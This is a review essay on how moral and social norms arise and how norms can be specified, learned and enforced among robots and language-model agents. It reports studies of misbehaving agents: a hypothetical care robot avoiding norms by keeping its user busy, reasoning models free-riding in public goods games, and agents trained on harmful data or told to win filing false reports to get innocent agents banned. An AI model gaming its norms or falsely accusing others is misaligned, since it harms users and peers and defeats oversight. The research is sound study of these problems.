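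To explain this result, Levine and her colleagues propose that people judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Their mathematical model of this process predicted the judgements well. The result is hard to explain if people judge an act only by its actual effects, because the effects did not change. Nor were people just applying an existing rule, since the hook was new and no rule covered it. Levine and her colleagues found a comparable pattern in children, and according to the Centre for Human Progress, it held even for the youngest they tested.

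Before adding a thirteenth cow to a shared pasture, a herder could likewise ask what would happen if all the others did the same. Such reasoning could help people arrive at a rule like Törbel's before the grass disappears. But it does not determine who counts as "everyone". If the villagers consider only other villagers, they will leave out the foreigner.

This method also gives a lone person much freedom. The last survivor beside a lake may use any hook she likes, as long as one person cannot exhaust the fish, because nobody else is there to do the same. Hardin's solitary bison hunter is in a similar position. But people do not judge every act this way, and Levine and her colleagues present the method as one among several. For example, the children who condemned hitting did not need to know how many others wanted to hit someone.

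### From what people do to what anyone ought to do

These studies show more about how morality lasts than about how it began. Fehr and Gächter saw contributions collapse when they removed punishment, and Ostrom traced a rule about cows through nearly five centuries, but nobody has comparable records of the first moral rules. If people in 60 societies all value returning favours, they may have inherited this from common ancestors, or each society may have developed it separately in response to the same problem. Either way, cooperation would be part of the explanation. The experiments make it quite likely that cooperation did much to shape human morality, since groups that cooperate do better and people will pay to stop cheating.

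None of this research could have found a morality that exists without a community. Ethnographers study groups and record the rules that matter to them, so a theory tested on ethnographies is rarely tested on people who live alone. Every participant in the experiments grew up among other people, and researchers cannot ethically raise a child in isolation to learn what she would think about hitting.

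Neither studies of hermits nor surveys of moral beliefs would settle whether morality requires a community. If anthropologists asked people in every society whether a man alone on an island may torment a goat, they would learn what people believe. But even if everyone gave the same answer, their upbringing could explain it, whether or not it was true.

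## Formal models of norms for artificial agents

The villagers of Törbel had centuries to develop rules for their pasture. An engineer who puts robots into a shared building can't wait that long, so the obvious approach is to write the rules first and program every robot to obey them. Some researchers have tried this in several ways, while others have modelled unwritten norms that exist only in how a group behaves.

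### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan every robot's movements, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. They proposed that a designer forbid certain actions in advance, such as driving on the left of a path. Each programmer gives up some freedom but can rely on the other robots to behave predictably.

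Their main example is a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse, on which robots move one square at a time and collide if they reach the same square. A law against moving would prevent collisions, but it would also stop the robots from getting where they need to go. Their first workable law sends all the robots round a single one-way loop that covers the whole grid, up the right-hand column and then back and forth across the rows on the way down. Because the robots all move at once, they never collide, even if they can't sense one another. But on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that needs to return to the square it has just left must make 9,999 moves.

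Their second law assumes that robots can detect others one square away. Under this law, a network of one-way streets covers the grid, with large blocks between them. Robots take turns at junctions in order of arrival, and follow more complicated rules inside the blocks. On a large grid n squares wide with few robots, a trip that would take n time units if the grid were empty takes about 3n. The trip uses hardly any extra energy, because robots can switch off while they wait.

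In the general version, a social law is a list of actions, each with the conditions under which it is forbidden. The designer also lists the situations that an agent may need to reach, such as standing at a particular loading bay. The law is *useful* if an agent in any of these situations can always reach any other by a permitted plan, whatever the other agents do within the law. The law must therefore forbid enough to stop other agents from ruining the plan, but still leave the agent a permitted plan to follow.

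Finding a useful law can be extremely hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by showing that a method for finding one could also solve a well-known kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the solver has to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. In the corresponding law-finding problem, an agent must pass through a row of doors, one for each clause. It can open the door for the example clause with action x, y or not-z, but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite (not-x, in the case of x). A law that gets the agent through every door exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 50 letters there are about a quadrillion combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such puzzle.

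This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the designer has to find the law only once. The problem also becomes manageable when each part of an agent's behaviour depends on just a few laws. For example, a robot's position may depend on the traffic rules but not on a rule about shutting windows.

A more serious limitation is that every agent is assumed to obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later observed that when agents have different designers, some of them may find it irrational to follow a given law. The robots on the grid don't punish one another, and they don't need recognition from one another to keep to the right. But a robot on its own would have no use for the law, because the law's only purpose is to keep robots out of each other's way.

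### From principles to checkable requirements

Social norms are harder to write down than traffic rules because they involve ideas such as privacy and respect. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage method for turning such ideas into requirements that software can check. Developers list what the agent can sense and do, then work out rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and others. Software checks the rules for contradictions, the developers build the agent to follow them, and other software checks the design. If any stage fails and nobody can fix the problem, the agent should not be used.

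Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree to it, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the end of the third minute, while the second forbids one until the end of the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. A second check reveals a worse problem. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would not call for help when it was most needed. Under the revised rule, a refusal counts only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability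 to tell whether someone is responsive.

Checking a design can also expose mistakes. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the software produced a sequence of events in which the call for help came too late. Such evidence is much stronger than a developer's assurance that the robot respects people's wellbeing, but it covers only the cases the rules describe. Under the revised rule, for example, the robot has no duty to call for help when someone says "no" because a stroke has left him confused.

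An agent may also exploit exceptions to norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to collecting rewards without doing what the designer wanted. The care robot must announce mealtimes unless the user is busy. If announcements slowed it down, a robot that learned by trial and error might discover that it could avoid them by keeping the user busy. Alcaraz proposes combining such learning with a separate component that weighs arguments about whether a norm applies. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but people still have to supply the norms and their exceptions or find a way to extract them from data.

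### A specification in prose

Anthropic takes a different approach with the constitution it published in 2026 for its Claude models. This long document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes in ordinary English the character and conduct the company wants. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people build weapons that could kill large numbers, but mostly it relies on the model's judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that clear rules are predictable and easy to check but can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgement can adapt to new situations.

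The constitution can therefore cover many more cases than the care robot's rules. A model trained on a great deal of text about strokes may infer that a confused refusal should not count for much, even though the document doesn't mention it. However, software can prove that a robot's design obeys a four-minute limit, but nobody can similarly prove that a model will follow a document like the constitution.

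In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to constitutions and similar documents because the text has no agreed structure. It does not separate lasting values from slogans or passing tastes, or show how one value supports another. They give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They prefer representations that record why a value matters, so that a system could apply it correctly in a new setting, but they admit this work is still mostly theoretical. The models that interpret these documents have become much better at working out a rule's purpose from context, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

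### Why a written specification has gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield used an idea from economics to argue that gaps are unavoidable. A builder and a client can't write a contract that covers every event, because they will fail to foresee some, find others too expensive to negotiate over, and know that a court couldn't verify others. Their contract works anyway because courts, trade customs and ordinary manners supply the unwritten terms.

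Like contracts, an AI system's instructions or rewards are incomplete. Suppose a robot is told to carry boxes across a room with a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, though nothing in his contract requires it, because he knows people would criticize him for knocking it over. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that wouldn't cover other things that might be in the way, such as a sleeping cat.

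Language models have largely overcome this difficulty, since they know that people value vases and cats. The argument is stronger where people disagree about the unwritten terms, or where the terms change. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) gives the example of one buyer who thinks any delivery within ten days is fine and another who runs a factory that needs its parts on the day they are due. A supplier can't tell from general knowledge of human culture which buyer it is dealing with, or whose view should prevail in a dispute.

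One proposal for filling the gaps is to consider the reasons for a rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many rules as stored results of agreements that people have reached or would reach. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. A self-driving car could estimate what everyone affected would agree to now. But drivers may disagree about whether the emergency is over, and a car that decides such questions for itself is harder for others to predict.

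The incompleteness argument convincingly shows that something besides the text has to settle unforeseen cases, but it doesn't show that this must be a community. The robot's owner, a court, or the robot's own judgement could settle them. A community becomes necessary only if the question is what its members expect, as it often is with manners and customs.

### How a shared classification produces order

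Hadfield and Weingast's model shows how a group could keep order without a government, police or an innate liking for rules. It has two buyers and one seller. Suppose each buyer pays 12 in advance for goods that cost the seller 7 to deliver, so she makes 5 on each honest sale. She can save 7 by sending one buyer something worthless. If only that buyer stays away next month, she loses 5 and comes out 2 ahead. If both stay away, she loses 10 and ends up 3 worse off, so only a joint boycott will deter her.

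The buyers reach a joint boycott in three steps.

1. **They adopt a shared classification.** Each buyer has his own idea of what counts as bad delivery, and the other can't easily work it out. They need a common source that sorts acts into wrongful and not wrongful, such as a court, a merchants' guild or the customs of a village as its elders explain them.
2. **They coordinate punishment.** One buyer boycotts the seller and announces which classification he is using. The other joins in if he expects that classification to protect him often enough too. From then on, each has a reason to boycott even when the other was the victim. If he went on buying, everyone would conclude that the scheme no longer suited him, and he would lose its protection.
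3. **The seller complies.** She can predict which acts will cost her both customers, so she avoids them.

The second step offers one explanation of why people punish on behalf of others. Unlike Boyd and Richerson's arrangement, it does not require them to fine those who fail to punish. It works most clearly when every member's participation is essential. In a town with a thousand buyers, a boycott would succeed even if any one of them stayed out, so each has less reason to join.

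Hadfield and Weingast also assume that classifying institutions already exist and do not explain where they come from. They do show that such an institution must be clear enough for both buyers to reach the same verdict, and stable enough for today's boycott to bring future protection. It must also be open to new arguments, because no one can list in advance every kind of delivery that might go wrong.

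An article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute emphasises that the model's members need not be human, because the model assumes only that they pursue their own goals. To take part, an AI agent would need *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust its conduct. An AI seller that correctly predicted boycotts would comply for the same reason as a human seller.

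In the model, therefore, someone can comply with a group's norms without being protected by them. The seller has no say in the classification, and the buyers need not owe her anything. Hadfield and Weingast add that if the two buyers belonged to an elite, and a third was a peasant whose business made no difference to the boycott, the classification could leave out wrongs done to him. By the same reasoning, it could leave out wrongs done to AI agents until the market had enough of them that a boycott would fail without them.

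### Precedents, sanctions and newcomers

Leibo and colleagues define norms without payoffs. In their theory of appropriateness, in which people act by continuing patterns learned from their culture, a behaviour is *normative* when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The definition has three parts:

- A pattern is *conventional* if people reproduce it because of precedent. If their memories contained different precedents, they would act differently.
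- It is *generically* conventional if it holds among strangers across a whole society, and not just within a family or a group of friends.
- A *sanction* is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval and so changes which behaviour seems fitting.

A sanction doesn't have to reach the person it is about. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister will never know, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave. The definition also allows two groups to sanction opposite things, since it does not require a norm to be useful or good.

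Leibo and colleagues then state two conjectures. The first is that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, because each act of disapproval sets a precedent for further disapproval, and one dissenter adds too little to outweigh the opposing precedents. The second is that newcomers will adopt the norms they find, because they see what others sanction.

Both are plausible, but the words "tend to" make the first hard to refute, especially since the theory is also meant to explain why norms sometimes change quickly. The second depends on how much a newcomer sees, because if everyone follows a norm, she won't see anyone punished for breaking it.

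The theory also covers norms that no one can fully write down. Leibo and colleagues distinguish *explicit* norms, such as laws, from *implicit* ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise a breach of an implicit norm but can't state a rule that covers every case. In a language model, an explicit norm is like an instruction in the prompt, and an implicit one is like a habit stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Leibo and colleagues note that changing the weights shapes a model's behaviour more reliably than giving it instructions. If so, developers may be able to train a model to follow a norm that no one can put into words, but they will also find it harder to say exactly what the model has learned.

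### What silly rules are good for

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) introduce *silly rules*, which people enforce although following them has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. They stress that such rules may mean a great deal to those who follow them. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who smoke the feathers on their arrows and carry far more arrows than they use. During one season, the Awá took 402 arrows on nine trips and shot nine of them. One man makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him.

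They argue that silly rules help people find out whether their neighbours still punish violations. In their simulation, agents in groups of 100 met in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeyed the rule in force if the bystander was a punisher of violations, and broke it otherwise. When the rule was important, the potential victim gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Silly rules had no effect on the victim's payoff. Members could leave at any time, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half the group were punishers.

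In the first test, 60% of the members were punishers and everyone was confident of this. Silly rules were then only a burden, because punishers gave up a little of their payoff at every meeting to show that they would punish. Groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

In the second test, the share of punishers was still 60%, but members were much less sure of it. After meeting one non-punisher, a confident member lowered her estimate from 60% to about 59%, while an unsure member lowered hers to 40%, which made staying seem like a mistake. When silly rules were easy to enforce and governed 90% of meetings, members could gather a lot of evidence at little risk. About three quarters of these groups survived the period studied, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members.

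In the third test, the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so membership did more harm than good. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Silly rules therefore made members better informed, but did not always hold the group together. The simulation fixes from the start who is a punisher, so it does not explain why anyone punishes.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents learn both to punish and to comply. The agents moved around a grid and learned by trial and error to collect berries, each worth 4 points. Berries of one colour were poisonous. Eating one had no effect for 100 time steps, after which every further berry was worth only 1 point, so an agent could hardly tell which berry had harmed it. Agents could also fire a beam that took 35 points from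 the target and 20 from the agent that fired it.

The experimenters compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and that taboo plus one on a harmless berry. An agent that broke a taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The taboo on poison helped because agents could learn to avoid the berry without understanding what it did. Similarly, some people in Latin America add ash to the pot when they cook maize, which prevents a deadly vitamin deficiency, though most can't say why they do it. Surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle stages of learning. Agents had more violations to practise on, and punishing took the same skill whichever berry the offender had eaten.

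This result supports the idea that agents can learn enforcement from silly rules. But the game marked offenders and rewarded anyone who punished them, so its agents did not have to agree on what was wrong or make a sacrifice on behalf of others. Both requirements are among the main obstacles to punishment in real groups.

Silly rules, such as dress codes, matter for AI systems that operate among people. A system that treated every enforced rule as equally important might, in an emergency, give up a safety rule as readily as a dress code. A system that ignored dress codes would offend people and might also leave them less sure whether anyone still enforces the rules that matter, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest could happen if many self-driving cars ignored the minor courtesies of the road.

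### Inferring a norm from others' conduct

A newcomer can also learn a rule by watching people who follow it. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan modelled this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Their agents have goals of their own but assume the group shares some set of norms. They consider many possible rules and adjust the probability of each as they watch what others do.

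Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against picking fruit by the river. She expects 80% of passers-by to pick the fruit without the rule and 10% with it. She sees three people walk past without picking any, which is (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91, times as likely if the rule exists. Her odds in favour of the rule rise from 1:9 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%, although she has seen nobody punished.

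In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, new agents quickly learned the norms of an existing population in this way. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms also converged on a common set, including rules for managing shared resources and for compensating agents whose work benefited everyone. The agents' conduct then gave later arrivals more evidence of the same rules.

The method assumes that shared norms exist. If three people passed the fruit because they had just eaten, the newcomer would infer a rule that did not exist. If she obeyed it, others might learn it from her, and the group could soon have a silly rule that nobody chose.

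### Where the models need a community

The table compares what each model says about the origin of a rule, how agents learn it and why they comply.

| Model | Where the rule comes from | How an agent learns it | Why it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot traffic (Shoham and Tennenholtz) | A designer writes it | A programmer builds it in | The model assumes obedience |
| Care robot (Calinescu and colleagues) | Developers agree it with the people concerned | Training | Software blocks violations |
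| Boycotts (Hadfield and Weingast) | An institution classifies acts and buyers act on it | It consults the public classification | It expects a boycott |
| Appropriateness (Leibo and colleagues) | A society has a habit of sanctioning | It sees or hears of sanctions | Precedent makes compliance seem fitting |
| Berries (Köster and colleagues) | The game marks offenders | Trial and error | Other agents punish it |
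| Rule inference (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | Agents share a belief in it | It watches others | It is disposed to follow shared norms |

A written rule can exist before there is a group to follow it, as the traffic law does. Hadfield and Weingast define order, and Leibo and colleagues define norms, so that neither can exist without a group. These definitions are reasonable for social norms, but they cannot show that a rule against cruelty lapses when the last neighbour dies, because none of these models contains a moral norm in Bicchieri's sense, one that people hold to apply whatever others do.

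**Learning.** An agent can learn what a rule is from a document, but it needs evidence about people to learn whether they expect anyone to follow it. This matters most for arbitrary rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore tests language models on 48 invented norms that are unlikely to be in their training data. Even so, someone can learn from a group without belonging to it, as the newcomer by the river could have done by watching from a hiding place.

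**Enforcement.** Enforcing norms requires a community only when no single party has enough control over the agent to prevent violations. Boycotts need at least two buyers, and other third-party punishment needs someone besides the offender and the victim. The care robot lives with one person, but its software stops it from breaking the rules whether or not anybody disapproves. People usually aren't under that much control by a single party, and AI agents that deal with strangers on behalf of many different owners won't be either.

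### How a sanction could reach an AI agent

In the berry game, offenders change colour, so everyone knows whom to punish. Real software agents have no such marker, and one that cheats may reappear a minute later under another name. If the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model were such an agent, she could save 7 by cheating, lose both customers, and win them back next month as a new firm, so the boycott would cost her nothing. Cheating would be unprofitable if she had to forfeit a deposit of 8 whenever she changed her name.

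Several proposals would make agents easier to recognise. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a particular chat session. People who deal with that instance could then look up information such as its safety certificates and past incidents, or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering AI agents, much as companies must register so that others can find them and take them to court. A registry could deny unregistered agents access to markets or payment systems.

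A boycott works only if the agent can be identified and the boycott threatens something that the agent, or someone who controls it, is trying to keep. An agent with no money and no further business with anyone may lose nothing. In that case the sanction has to fall on its owner, who can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Courts can sanction an agent with its own funds more directly, which is one reason Leibo and colleagues gave for treating some agents as legal persons.

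The agent's later conduct must also depend on the criticism it received. A person remembers being shamed, but many AI agents start each task with no memory of the last, and thousands of copies may be running at once. Criticising one copy will not improve the others unless a shared record or further training passes the lesson on to them. If it is passed on, the effect could be much greater than among people, because one well-chosen correction might change the behaviour of every copy.

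## Controlled experiments with AI agents in cooperation problems

The agents in the berry game had to learn everything by trial and error, whereas language models have already been trained on text about fairness, overfishing and free riding. Researchers have had agents built on these models play versions of the games that economists use in experiments with people.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to see whether language-model agents would ruin a shared resource. In one version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

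1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The simulation announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them freely.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. The agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake without reducing the stock. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. The instructions encouraged neither greed nor restraint.

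Each model played 15 times. GPT-4o made the resource last the full 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B, used it up in the first month.

The agents seem to have failed more from poor forecasting than from selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit from the catches they expected others to take also kept the resource going longer. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more. When agents could talk, about half of what they said was negotiation, and hardly any of it was criticism or punishment. Models from 2026 are far better at this kind of calculation, so we can't infer much about them from the survival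 rates.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the question "What if everybody does that?", which seems to guide people's judgements about the new fishing hook in Levine and colleagues' study. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

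However, the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not work out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise presents the sentence as a remedy for agents that may be unable to predict the long-term effects of their actions. The improvement may therefore come more from the number than from the moral idea. An experimenter could separate the two by giving some agents only the limit and asking others the question without telling them the answer.

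In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The fish stock then lasted the full year in five of 15 runs, down from eight, and the average agent's catch fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month but cut back after the others raised it in discussion, so criticism can change such an agent's conduct even when nobody can fine it. Later work has given agents stronger means of control. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines institutions that agents can alter as the resource runs down.

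### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents the power to punish in a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each round, every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token or take away 3. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

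The experimenters ran the games between January and March 2025. The o1 and o3-mini models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
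| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |

In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes a similar claim about agents competing for scarce resources.

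The table does not show that reasoning caused the free riding. The o1 models differ from Llama in many other ways, and o3-mini contributed more on average when it was set to reason for longer. But o3-mini was run only once at its highest setting, as was o1-preview, so that comparison is weak too. These are early reasoning models, and later ones may behave differently.

Llama's generosity was not clearly moral either. It wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 to the contributor, so the claim about its own payoff is false unless rewards from the other players make up the difference. Llama may have cooperated partly because it misunderstood the game.

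People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. All seven agents ran on the same model, so the generous models never met a determined free rider, and it is unclear whether they would have protected themselves against one.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Agreeing on a convention is easier than sharing a resource such as a lake, because nobody gains by breaking the convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents meet in random pairs and choose from ten letters. Two agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings but was not told about a wider population. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on a single letter within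 about 15 rounds, while those running on Llama 2 took longer.

In games with only two letters, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. Groups also favoured one of the two letters, even when agents had no preference in their first choice.

Critics objected that nobody can distinguish such results from data leakage, since the models may be repeating what they have read about similar experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the groups' preference for particular letters, which the individual agents did not share at the start. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting a known result, because reading about the game would not tell them which letter should win. But the habit of repeating whatever worked last time could still come from training.

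Testing one agent is a poor way to predict what a population will do, and a group's preference can even be the opposite of its members'. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations using the choices that four models made after each possible history. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups based on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

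### A thousand agents

The agents in those experiments earned points for agreeing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) removed that incentive. Half the agents started with one meaningless opinion and half with another. The experimenters repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree.

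Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion with a probability of about 0.60 if β is 1 and 0.77 if β is 3. If β is 0, it chooses at random.

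A group can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited agreement to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

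*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that these limits reflect how well a model reads a long list. In its tests, models always recognised a majority of 75%, but they detected slim majorities less reliably as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had attributed the limits to the social setting, because they found that models could count equally well whatever the length of the list. Giving agents the totals instead of a list of names would help settle the disagreement.

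De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that populations of well-behaved agents could go wrong together through conformity alone. That is possible, but these agents had no reason to prefer either opinion, so they gave up nothing by following the majority. They might resist a majority that was plainly mistaken. Their agreement is also not a convention as philosophers usually define it, because no agent had any interest in matching the others.

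### What a committed minority can do

The groups studied by Flint Ashery and colleagues kept a letter indefinitely once they had agreed on it. The experimenters then added agents that always used a different letter. If there were too few of these committed agents, the population remained mixed. Above a certain number, all the other agents switched to the new letter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines this tipping point as the smallest committed share that converts a population in at least half of all runs.

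In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Among the AI agents, it varied with the model and the letters, and a letter that groups already favoured was harder to displace. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 Qwen agents that had agreed on the word "Green". The share of committed agents needed to convert them to "Red" approached a fixed value as the population grew. Enlarging an already large population therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can add committed agents in proportion.

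Like people who hold a moral norm, the committed agents can change the behavior of everyone who conforms to the majority. But they would spread a harmful rule equally well, since the result depends only on the minority's persistence.

### Agents that report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) tested what happens when agents can get one another banned. It used three settings, each lasting 15 rounds. Marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users, chatbots competed to give the answer that simulated users preferred, and fishing agents shared a lake in a setting adapted from GovSim.

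Each agent's prompt contained the rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Any agent could report another, and a banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the game. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken the rules, so the experimenters could tell accurate reports from false ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reached the same verdict on 81–89% of the agents.

The agents all ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, and half were meant to behave badly. In some runs, the experimenters trained the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, and the good agents on sound advice and secure code. None of this training material concerned marketing, fishing or reporting. In other runs, they told the bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

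At first, any report led to an immediate ban. The badly trained agents broke more rules than the others, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports. Well-behaved agents were banned almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the badly trained agents mostly reported real violations, probably because another agent's overfishing also hurt them. But when they were told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishery's agents within three rounds. Like the students in some cities who punished generous players, these agents punished others who had done nothing wrong.

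Ye and Steinhardt then tried four safeguards:

- A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, checks every report and bans the accused only if it finds a clear violation.
- The small model checks every report, and the reporter is banned if the report proves false.
- Each agent has a reputation based on its past reports, and the small model checks an accusation only when the reputations behind it add up to enough.
- Reputation works in the same way, but each further false report does more damage than the last.

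Under the simpler reputation scheme, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). An agent that has filed ten of each has a reputation of 0.52, not far below the 0.67 it started with. If the first false report instead counts as three false reports, the second as six, the third as nine and so on, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07.

The scores below compare how likely each scheme was to ban a rule-breaker with how likely it was to ban an innocent agent. Random bans would score 1, and higher scores are better.

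| Scheme | Marketing, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishery, bad training | Marketing, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishery, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and ban false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
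| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

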